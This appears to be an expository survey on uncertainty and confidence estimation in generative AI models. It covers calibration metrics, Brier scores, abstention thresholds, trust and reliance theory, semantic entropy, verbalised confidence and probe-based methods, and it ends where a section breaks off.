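# Uncertainty, decisions and trust in generative AI: formal frameworks and their limits

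## Background: uncertainty, calibration, trust and reliance

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns in existing data. The best-known kind is the large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, which answers almost any question in fluent prose but gets some answers wrong. Researchers who study uncertainty in generative AI ask how likely a particular answer is to be right, whether a number can express that likelihood accurately, and what a person who sees the number should do. Most of their tools predate these models. Weather forecasters worked out how to score probabilities, decision theorists worked out when to act on them, and psychologists who studied autopilots and factory controllers introduced many of the terms used to discuss trust.

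### Why a probable sentence need not be a true one

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This random draw, called sampling, is why one question can get several answers. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) gives the example "The sun rises in the …", which may continue with "east", but at other times with "west", "morning" or "bread". Some systems instead always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), which makes the output repeatable, including any mistakes.

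Let $x$ be the question and $o_1, \ldots, o_T$ the tokens of the answer. In the notation of *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on training models to admit when they do not know, $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the question and all the earlier tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

$$P(o \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$$

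The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of one string of words, which differs from the probability that the answer is true. It tends to fall with length, so a true sentence of twenty tokens at 0.9 each gets $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. It is also split among different wordings of the same answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that the token probabilities of a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, rather than over the claim itself. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives 35% to "Canberra", 25% to "It's Canberra", 20% to "The capital is Canberra" and 20% to "Sydney". No single wording gets more than 35%, but the three Canberra answers total 80%. Adding up the paraphrases works for a claim this short, but a complicated claim has a vast number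 of them, with no clear boundary between a paraphrase and a different claim.

Even the 80% measures only how likely the model is to produce a given text. Training fits a model to a body of writing, so the model can give a common mistake a high probability. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test on which models reproduce familiar human misconceptions, to show that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. But models also guess, as when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

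Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 offered as the probability that a given answer is correct. Researchers still use token probabilities as a stand-in for it, since they require no extra prompts or samples. *CalibraRL* averages them over the answer, which removes the penalty for length but can hide a low probability on a decisive token. For example, if nine routine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that gives the year of an event has 0.10, the average is 0.90. Only a comparison with results can show whether such a number qualifies as confidence.

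### Calibration and discrimination

Write $c$ for the confidence in an answer and $y$ for the result, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated when, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

so that of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct. This is a property of groups of answers; one wrong answer cannot refute a confidence of 80%. It also depends on the grader. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that exact-match grading fails a valid answer that is missing from the reference list, and every such slip makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

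Because confidence can take any value, researchers usually sort the $n$ answers into bins of similar confidence. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers, with average confidence $\text{conf}(b)$ and a share $\text{acc}(b)$ of them correct, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \, \lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its calibration. A common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer $i$ has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer $j$, with ties counting half:

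$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

Three invented models show the difference between calibration and discrimination. They give the same answers to 100 questions: 48 of 50 easy ones are right, and 12 of 50 hard ones. Flat assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Sharp assigns 96% to the easy answers and 24% to the hard ones, while Inflated assigns 100% and 92%. Flat and Sharp both have an ECE of zero, but Flat's AUROC is 0.5 and Sharp's is 0.875. Inflated has the same AUROC as Sharp and an ECE of 0.36. Anyone with a record of past results can turn Inflated into Sharp by relabelling 100% as 96% and 92% as 24%. Relabelling cannot turn Flat into Sharp, because Flat gives easy and hard answers the same confidence.

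### The Brier score and proper scoring

The Brier score puts both qualities into one number, the mean squared gap between confidence and result:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A correct answer with 50% confidence scores 0.25. The score has a property that matters a good deal for training and testing. If an answer's true chance of being correct is $p$ and the stated confidence is $c$, the expected score is

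$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $c = p$ and nowhere else. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call a scoring rule proper if the true probability gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score. A rule that charged the plain gap $\lvert c - y \rvert$ would not even be proper: with $p = 0.8$, the best report under it is 100%. The leftover term $p(1-p)$ explains why a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score well above zero.

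When confidence takes a limited set of values and each value has its own bin, the score splits exactly into three parts. With $\bar{y}$ for overall accuracy,

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b))^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}(b) - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

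Base uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. The other two terms depend on the confidence.

| Model | ECE | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Sharp | 0 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Inflated | 0.36 | 0.232 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.342 |

ECE cannot distinguish Flat from Sharp, and this problem also arises in practice. Lin and colleagues used addition and subtraction problems to choose one constant confidence, then applied it to GPT-3's answers on harder arithmetic, including multiplication and division. The constant had a calibration error of 8.5 percentage points, slightly better than the 9.4 of a confidence taken from the probability of the answer's own tokens. But the token-based confidence had the better Brier score (times 100), 10.4 against 15.3 for the constant. A low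 ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence number is useful.

Results can also depend on the number of bins. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins, the plots looked drastically different. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that the choice matters less in larger datasets, though Dimitriadis and colleagues cite instability in large ones too. Their remedy is to derive the bins from the data. The algorithm orders the forecasts by stated probability and merges neighbours wherever a higher forecast goes with a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall. The merged groups serve as bins, and each forecast is recalibrated to the observed frequency in its bin. Calibration error is the improvement in score from this recalibration, and discrimination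 is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the best constant forecast.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points, and abstaining ("I don't know") earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

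If $L = 9$, a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −9, and abstaining scores 0. The threshold for answering is then 9/10. An answer with a 95% chance of being right gains half a point on average, one with a 90% chance gains nothing, and one with an 80% chance loses a full point. If $L = 0$, as on an ordinary test with no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero and guessing never lowers the score.

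Kalai and colleagues use the formula in reverse, to derive the penalty from the threshold. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, much as India's JEE entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT penalised wrong answers. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users, and that correct, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. Abstaining is seldom without a downside either. If it loses a point, because somebody must then look the answer up, the threshold in the +1/−9 case falls from 90% to 80%.

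The rule requires the true probability $p$, but only the model's confidence $c$ is available. If the three invented models use $c$ as $p$ in the +1/−9/0 case, Flat never reaches 90%, so it always abstains and scores 0. Sharp answers the 50 easy questions and scores 48 − 18 = 30. Inflated answers every question and scores 60 − 360 = −300. Calibration kept Flat from losing points, but gaining points required discrimination.

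### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is held by the person, whereas the concepts discussed so far concern the system. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Trustworthiness is a property of the other party, which the paper divides into ability, benevolence and integrity. Trusting someone is also different from acting on that trust. A supervisor who is willing to hand an important account to an employee already trusts the employee, but takes a risk only when handing it over.

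Mayer and colleagues were describing trust between people. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because trust requires another party. A language model falls awkwardly between a person and the weather. Its ability varies by topic, and benevolence and integrity seem to describe the company behind it better than the software. Lee and See adapt these qualities to automation in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on machines such as autopilots. In their account, people base their trust on a machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it).

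Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Mayer's definition of trust as a willingness is a step closer to behaviour. Operators may trust a system but not rely on it, because they have no time to switch it on or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on automation too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

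In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) tie trustworthiness to an explicit "contract", such as answering a certain kind of question correctly. A model is trustworthy for a given contract if it can keep it, and users' trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring users' trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. Trust that came from a polished interface would not change.

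Jacovi and colleagues' treatment of correctness connects trust to the statistics above. Suppose a classifier is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but comes with an explanation that reveals which cases it tends to get right. A user can then depend on it for those cases, though its accuracy has not changed. On this account, the user needs to be able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and Jacovi and colleagues name calibrated probabilities as one way to make this possible. Strictly, this requires discrimination, which calibration does not guarantee. Flat's probabilities are calibrated but would not show the user which outputs are more likely to be correct.

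Lee and See apply nearly the same two ideas to a person's trust in a system. Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the system can do, and it has good resolution when it rises and falls with differences in capability. They add specificity, the degree to which trust follows a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. For a chatbot, specific trust varies from answer to answer. Warranted trust in Jacovi's sense requires less. Someone who treats an 80% reliable model as infallible, but would lose some faith if it got worse, has trust that is partly warranted and badly calibrated.

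Terms in this literature overlap. A systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) lists appropriate trust, warranted trust, justified trust and appropriate reliance among its keywords. Jacovi and colleagues reserve "reliance" for things that nobody thinks have intentions, such as a stool. For generative AI, it is more useful to define reliance as behaviour. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system whose result they cannot be sure of, and reliance is what the person does with the output, whether they follow, check or override it. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions.

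### What makes reliance appropriate

In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) describe the two failures as relying on a system when it is incorrect and failing to rely on it when it is correct. This definition is easy to apply, but it means judging decisions in hindsight. In the +1/−9/0 case, a person who acts on answers with a well-founded 95% confidence is right to do so, yet one time in twenty the answer will be wrong and they will appear to have trusted the system too much.

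A standard closer to the answer-or-abstain rule is whether the person made the choice with the best expected result, given what they could know at the time. That choice depends on the stakes, the time and effort needed to check, and the person's own skill. Following a model that is right 70% of the time makes sense for someone who would be right 55% of the time alone. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone would do better not to follow it, unless there is some sign of which of its answers are correct.

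Five steps connect the token probabilities to the person's action: estimating a confidence, calibrating it against results, using it to decide whether to answer, communicating it to the user, and relying on the answer to the right degree. A step can fail even when the ones before it succeed. Suppose a screen shows each of Sharp's 100 answers with its perfectly calibrated confidence, 96% or 24%, but the user ignores these numbers and acts on every answer, because users often misjudge a model's reliability. The score is −300, the same as with Inflated.

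## How uncertainty is estimated from a generative model

Researchers derive a confidence like Sharp's 96% from token probabilities, from repeated answers to the same question, from the model's own statement, or from the numbers inside the network as it writes. The choice often depends on access, because someone who uses a closed model over the internet may see only its text, while someone who runs an open model can inspect everything. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also covers Bayesian methods and ensembles, which compare several versions of a model with different parameters, but these usually require extra training or several copies of the model. The methods below work with one finished model and score one answer at a time. Agents that act in many steps pose further problems.

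### Token probabilities

The cheapest estimator takes a single answer and the probability that the model gave to each of its tokens. Because the product of these probabilities falls with length, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, as in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026):

$$c_{\text{seq}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})\right)$$

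Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each now score 0.9 instead of 0.12. A single improbable token also lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. The answer with nine routine tokens and one improbable year scores 0.79 instead of 0.90. That is still high, given that the only informative token had a probability of 10%. The score also still depends on length. If the model adds ten more routine tokens around the same year, the score rises to 0.88, even though the year is no more probable. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) therefore calls this kind of score a length-biased proxy for confidence.

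A less obvious weakness is that a token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct, on four sets of questions. They then recomputed the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average score was 0.15 when only the question came before the answer, and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as the scale of their scores.

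The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both set-ups. It beat the token probabilities in one and lost to them in the other, although the answers and grading were the same. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which measure did better changed between set-ups by more than chance could explain. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. The natural choice is to compute the token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, since any other prompt gives probabilities for text the model did not write in response to it. Even then, the average token score exceeded the accuracy in all 20 combinations.

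### Agreement among samples

Another approach ignores the probabilities and asks the same question several times. If the $K$ sampled answers are $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ and $\hat{a}$ is the most common one, the estimate is the share of samples that agree with it:

$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

Suppose that, in ten answers, a model dates the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1932 six times, 1930 three times and 1923 once. The estimated probability of 1932 is then 60%. This method needs only the model's text output, so it works with closed models. But it requires ten answers instead of one, which takes a lot of computation when each includes a long chain of reasoning. The estimate is also coarse. With two samples, for example, any answer that appears can only get 50% or 100%.

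Like a token probability, the 60% measures how often the model gives the answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. Multiple-choice letters and numbers are easy to count, but counting whole-sentence answers requires deciding which ones agree. Some methods compare every pair of samples and compute their overall similarity. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning.

### Semantic entropy

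Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues brought it to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2024. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A separate, smaller language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy, a standard measure of spread.

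Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, write the probability of a meaning $m$ as the total probability of all the sentences $s$ that express it. The entropy $H$ then follows:

$$p(m \mid x) = \sum_{s \in m} P(s \mid x), \qquad H = -\sum_{m} p(m \mid x) \ln p(m \mid x)$$

In practice the samples replace the full set of sentences, and the simplest version counts the samples in each group. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

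The ten answers about the bridge fall into meanings of 6, 3 and 1, with estimated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

This is roughly the entropy of two and a half equally likely meanings. If all ten answers had different wordings and nobody grouped them by meaning, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, and the model would look far more uncertain than it was.

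Entropy reflects how the answers outside the largest group are split, which simple agreement ignores. Ten answers in groups of 6 and 4 have an entropy of 0.67 nats, while groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have 1.23, though agreement is 60% in both cases. But entropy is computed for the whole question, so the six answers of 1932 and the single answer of 1923 all get 0.90. Entropy also isn't limited to the range 0 to 1, so turning it into confidence requires a record of how often answers with similar entropy were right.

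Grouping can fail too. "It opened on 19 March 1932" implies "It opened in 1932", but the reverse is false, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other separates them even though they do not conflict. If this splits the six answers into groups of 4 and 2, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28. Computer programs are even harder to group, because two very different programs can do the same job. Varied meanings do not always indicate failure either. When Foodeei and colleagues had a model explore several openings for each answer, its outputs became more varied in meaning, but the share of coding problems it solved within two attempts rose by 48.8%.

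The most serious problem arises when there is no variety at all. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. There is one group with a probability of 1, and

$$H = -1 \ln 1 = 0$$

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and always answers "Sydney", the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. Ten answers of "Canberra" would also give zero. Entropy measures only how much the answers differ, so it doesn't detect an error that the model always makes. Using the share of matching answers as the confidence score has the same problem, since "Sydney" would score 100%. More samples cannot help if the model never gives another answer. If it sometimes does, ten samples may be too few to show it, because an answer with a probability of 10% is missing from all ten about 35% of the time.

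### Asking the model

Verbalised confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. It requires no calculation beyond converting a percentage to a probability. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that verbalised confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Later comparisons gave conflicting results, and Kim and Kang's results suggest that differences in measurement explain part of the conflict.

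A related method shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses token probabilities in place of a written number. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the log-probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false", then

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0} + e^{\ell_1}}$$

The usual failure is overconfidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that better prompts do not consistently remove it, but that combining stated confidence with repeated samples can help. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training improved estimates from stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated samples.

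A model's stated confidence can also depend little on the answer it accompanies. Kim and Kang replaced the model's answer with other answers and had the model write only the probability. The probability barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for the model's own mistakes. Small models may also fail to state their confidence in a usable format. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, asked four models with at most 8 billion parameters to assess their own answers to medical questions. They could extract both a verdict and a rating from only 32% to 59% of the responses, depending on the model, and in those responses they found no strong correlation between the self-assessments and correctness.

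### Classifiers trained on internal states

As a model writes, each token leaves a long list of numbers inside the network, called a hidden state. A researcher can collect hidden states from many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. In the simplest case, with hidden state $h$ and learned weights $w$ and $b$,

$$c_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

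A classifier can be trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. Azaria and Mitchell introduced a well-known version in 2023. Once trained, the classifier needs only one answer per question. In principle it can also detect an error that the model repeats across samples, which sampling would miss, if the hidden states of such errors differ from those of correct answers. The method requires labelled answers for training and access to the model's hidden states. The classifier learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in those examples, and that pattern may not hold for another subject or model.

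Ermilova and colleagues tested such a classifier on the answers of MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 72.5% in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and on wrong answers, for which 50% is chance. Another classifier, which received only eight summaries of the model's token probabilities and their entropies, scored 72.9%. In this test, the hidden state was no more useful than these simpler statistics, but the test covered only one model and one task, and the hidden-state classifier was very simple and used only the last layer at the last token.

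### How the methods compare now

Two comparisons from 2026 favour different methods. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used 17 tasks, mostly multiple choice, to compare stated confidence, agreement and the plain average of the two. When they took several samples, they averaged the stated confidence across those that gave the most common answer. The table shows the AUROC.

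| Method | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technology | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

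On average, stated confidence beats agreement at every number of samples, and two samples with the combined method beat eight with either method alone. Law questions are one exception, where eight samples gave agreement an AUROC of 0.67 and stated confidence 0.59. The combination probably works because the two methods fail on different questions. If a model writes "95%" beside three different answers, the disagreement still indicates uncertainty, and if it repeats a doubtful answer, the confidence it states may still be low. Del and colleagues measured only discrimination, so their figures do not show whether the combined number is calibrated.

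Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia questions, school mathematics and programming. Methods that measure agreement among sampled answers did best. When the models answered without reasoning first, Deg and EigV, which compare the meanings of every pair of samples, ranked highest. Deg measures how dissimilar the pairs are on average, and EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings without forcing each answer into one group. The plain probability of the answer's tokens came next, followed by methods that ask the model to judge itself. On trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B, EigV had an AUROC of 0.84, semantic entropy 0.81, length-normalised probability 0.61 and stated confidence 0.52.

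The overall ranking is somewhat doubtful because it comes from four models with no more than 4 billion parameters each, and it averages seven measures, several of which reward calibration. Llama 3.2 1B got almost all the mathematics problems wrong. Its plain token probabilities were tiny, so they matched its low accuracy well and had an ECE of 0.04, while the length-normalised version had an ECE of 0.75. Yet the two scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.61.

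How well these methods work also depends a lot on the task. When Qwen3 1.7B reasoned before answering mathematics problems, Deg had an AUROC of 0.88, semantic entropy 0.74 and stated confidence 0.57. On programming problems, many methods were close to chance. Deg scored only 0.41 on these problems for the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so it tended to give wrong programs higher confidence than correct ones, although the test has just 164 problems.

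The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Stated confidence depends on a model's ability to assess itself, and Ou and colleagues found that such methods worked better on the larger models within each family. Del and colleagues' models were larger still and had been trained to reason. Ou and colleagues' results also give some support for combining methods. On mathematics with DeepSeek-V3, BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's self-assessment, had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.68 for Deg. For a model that reasons, averaging stated confidence and agreement over a few samples therefore looks like the best default. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the ranking could be different for those.

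### An expert model as the reference

All of these methods except the trained classifier judge a model by its own behaviour, so they can miss errors it makes consistently. Ermilova and colleagues use an outside reference. They call the model under assessment the student and the source of the reference answers the expert. The expert, usually a much larger model, answers a set of questions in advance. A student's token counts as correct if it matches the token at the same position in the expert's answer.

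For each token that occurs at least 1,000 times, the method finds the direction in the student's hidden states that best separates matches from mismatches. It scores a new token by where its hidden state lies along that direction and accepts the token if the score exceeds a threshold. Once the directions are found, scoring a new answer requires only the student. The method then combines the scores with summaries of the ordinary token probabilities and entropies, 15 indicators in all, and a classifier trained on labelled answers uses them to predict whether the whole answer is right.

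Ermilova and colleagues prove that, with enough independent examples, the acceptance and rejection rates measured in preparation come close to the true ones. They also outline a looser version for examples that depend on each other, as the tokens in a text do. But the guarantee covers the chance that the method accepts a token that matches the expert's, whereas a user would want to know the chance that an accepted token is a match. Suppose the method accepts 90% of matches and rejects 80% of mismatches, and 20 tokens in 100 match. It accepts 18 matches and 16 mismatches, so only 53% of the accepted tokens are matches.

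The tests covered three domains. The simplest was BF, a programming language with eight commands. For this domain, a compiler replaced the larger model. The others were mathematics problems and multiple-choice medical questions. The last two columns give the best balanced accuracy without and with the expert-based indicators.

| Domain | Student | Expert | Source of right/wrong labels | Without | With |
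|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF programs | Custom model, 22 million parameters | Compiler | Running the program | 62.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen2.5-32B, using the expert's solution | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, without it | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| Medicine | Four models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.7 | 69.7–85.6% | 70.4–86.0% |

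Outside BF, the gains are less than one percentage point, and they are partly due to how the results were selected. Ermilova and colleagues trained a classifier on every combination of the 15 indicators and reported the best one. The best of a larger set of combinations tends to beat the best of a smaller set, even if the added indicators are useless. The large gain on BF was smaller in a separate significance test with a stronger baseline, where adding the expert-based indicators raised balanced accuracy from 79.5% to 80.9%.

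Ermilova and colleagues found that transfer was uneven when they trained classifiers on each of seven combinations of domain, student and labelling method and applied them to all seven. Replacing one ordinary indicator with the average expert-based score improved the AUROC in 25 of 49 cases, about what chance would produce. Adding more expert-based indicators made transfer worse. Even within mathematics, a classifier trained on the first batch of problems reached only 57% on a second batch under DeepSeek-V3.2's labels. Ermilova and colleagues attribute this poor result to a rise in the share of correct answers from 29% in the first batch to 72% in the second. Each new domain or student also requires new preparation with an expert.

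Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the models rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose the expert is right on 90 of 100 questions, and that both models are right on 63 and give the same wrong answer on 7. Then 90% of their 70 shared answers are right, which is no better than the expert's accuracy overall, so agreement gives the user no further reason to trust an answer. If the models never made the same mistake, all of their shared answers would be right. Ermilova and colleagues did not measure how often their students and experts shared errors, and they do not treat the expert as an authority on truth.

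Disagreement with the expert is also weak evidence of error, at least when measured token by token. If a student begins a correct solution with one extra word, most of its later tokens no longer line up with the expert's. The effect is clearest in BF, because running a program shows whether it works. The student wrote 3,818 correct programs, of which 1,490 (39%) differed from the programs in its training data. The expert-based scores for these new programs were concentrated near zero, much like the scores for wrong ones, so the method had learned to recognise familiar programs better than correct ones.

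In mathematics and medicine, even the final labels came from other models. Qwen2.5-32B, which compared each solution with the expert's, marked 94% of the 6,845 mathematics solutions correct, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which looked for the first mistake, marked 50% correct. Ermilova and colleagues trust DeepSeek's labels more. Because the labels differ so much, a score of about 70% in these domains mostly shows how well a classifier can predict another model's labels.

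### Images and signals

With images and signals, there may be no single right output to compare with. Many different pictures would satisfy a request for a dog on a beach, and common quality scores compare a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, so they cannot identify one bad picture. Bench (2026), in *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis*, proposes judging an output by the decision that depends on it. Bench's example is the optical pulse signal that a wearable device records, which doctors can use to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A generative model removed artificial noise from the recordings, and a separate classifier then looked for atrial fibrillation. The entropy of the classifier's prediction served as the uncertainty of the cleaned signal. The classifier's AUROC was 0.84 on the original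 recordings, 0.75 on the noisy ones and 0.80 after cleaning. It was 0.85 on the three quarters of cleaned signals with the lowest entropy, so entropy helped to filter out poor results. But entropy cannot fully separate a badly cleaned signal from a recording that was hard to classify anyway, and it can be low even when the classifier is wrong. The classifier missed every case of atrial fibrillation among the signals with the very lowest entropy.

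## Telling ignorance apart from ambiguity

As with cleaned signals, the entropy of text outputs measures how much they vary but not why. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model gives each name in five of ten samples, the semantic entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. It would be the same if the user had specified the 1967 film and the model, not knowing the answer, guessed each name equally often. The model should ask "Which film?" in the first case and search or abstain in the second.

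Some variation in a model's answers requires no action. A model asked to name a city in France can give ten different correct answers. *MAQA* (2024) reports that uncertainty estimates are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when a question has several correct answers.

Researchers call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that belongs to the question or the world aleatoric. As *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) explains, better data or models can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data will not help if the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric. Ambiguity fits this division poorly because more training data can't reveal which film a user has in mind, but asking the user can.

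### The Bayesian split

A Bayesian treats the correct model as unknown and gives each candidate, with parameters $\theta$, a probability. The overall prediction is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Its entropy has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(y \mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid x, \theta)\right]}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

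Expected entropy is the average uncertainty that would remain if we learned which candidate was correct. Mutual information is the average uncertainty that learning this would remove, and it is large when the candidates disagree. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, and each gives a probability that the answer to a question is "yes".

| Case | Candidate A | Candidate B | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
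|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat disagreement | 100% | 0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Shared doubt | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Partial disagreement | 90% | 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The average prediction is 50% in every row, so the total is always $\ln 2$. Under flat disagreement, each candidate gives one outcome a probability of 100%, so its entropy is zero. All the uncertainty is about which candidate is correct, and a single observed result would show which one. Under shared doubt, the candidates make the same prediction, so finding out which is correct would not reduce the uncertainty.

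### One set of weights

A deployed language model has a single set of parameters, so the formula gives that set a probability of 1. The expected entropy then equals the total entropy, and the mutual information is zero. If the model splits its probability evenly between two names for the 1967 film, the formula classifies all 0.69 nats of entropy as noise, even though a search would find the answer.

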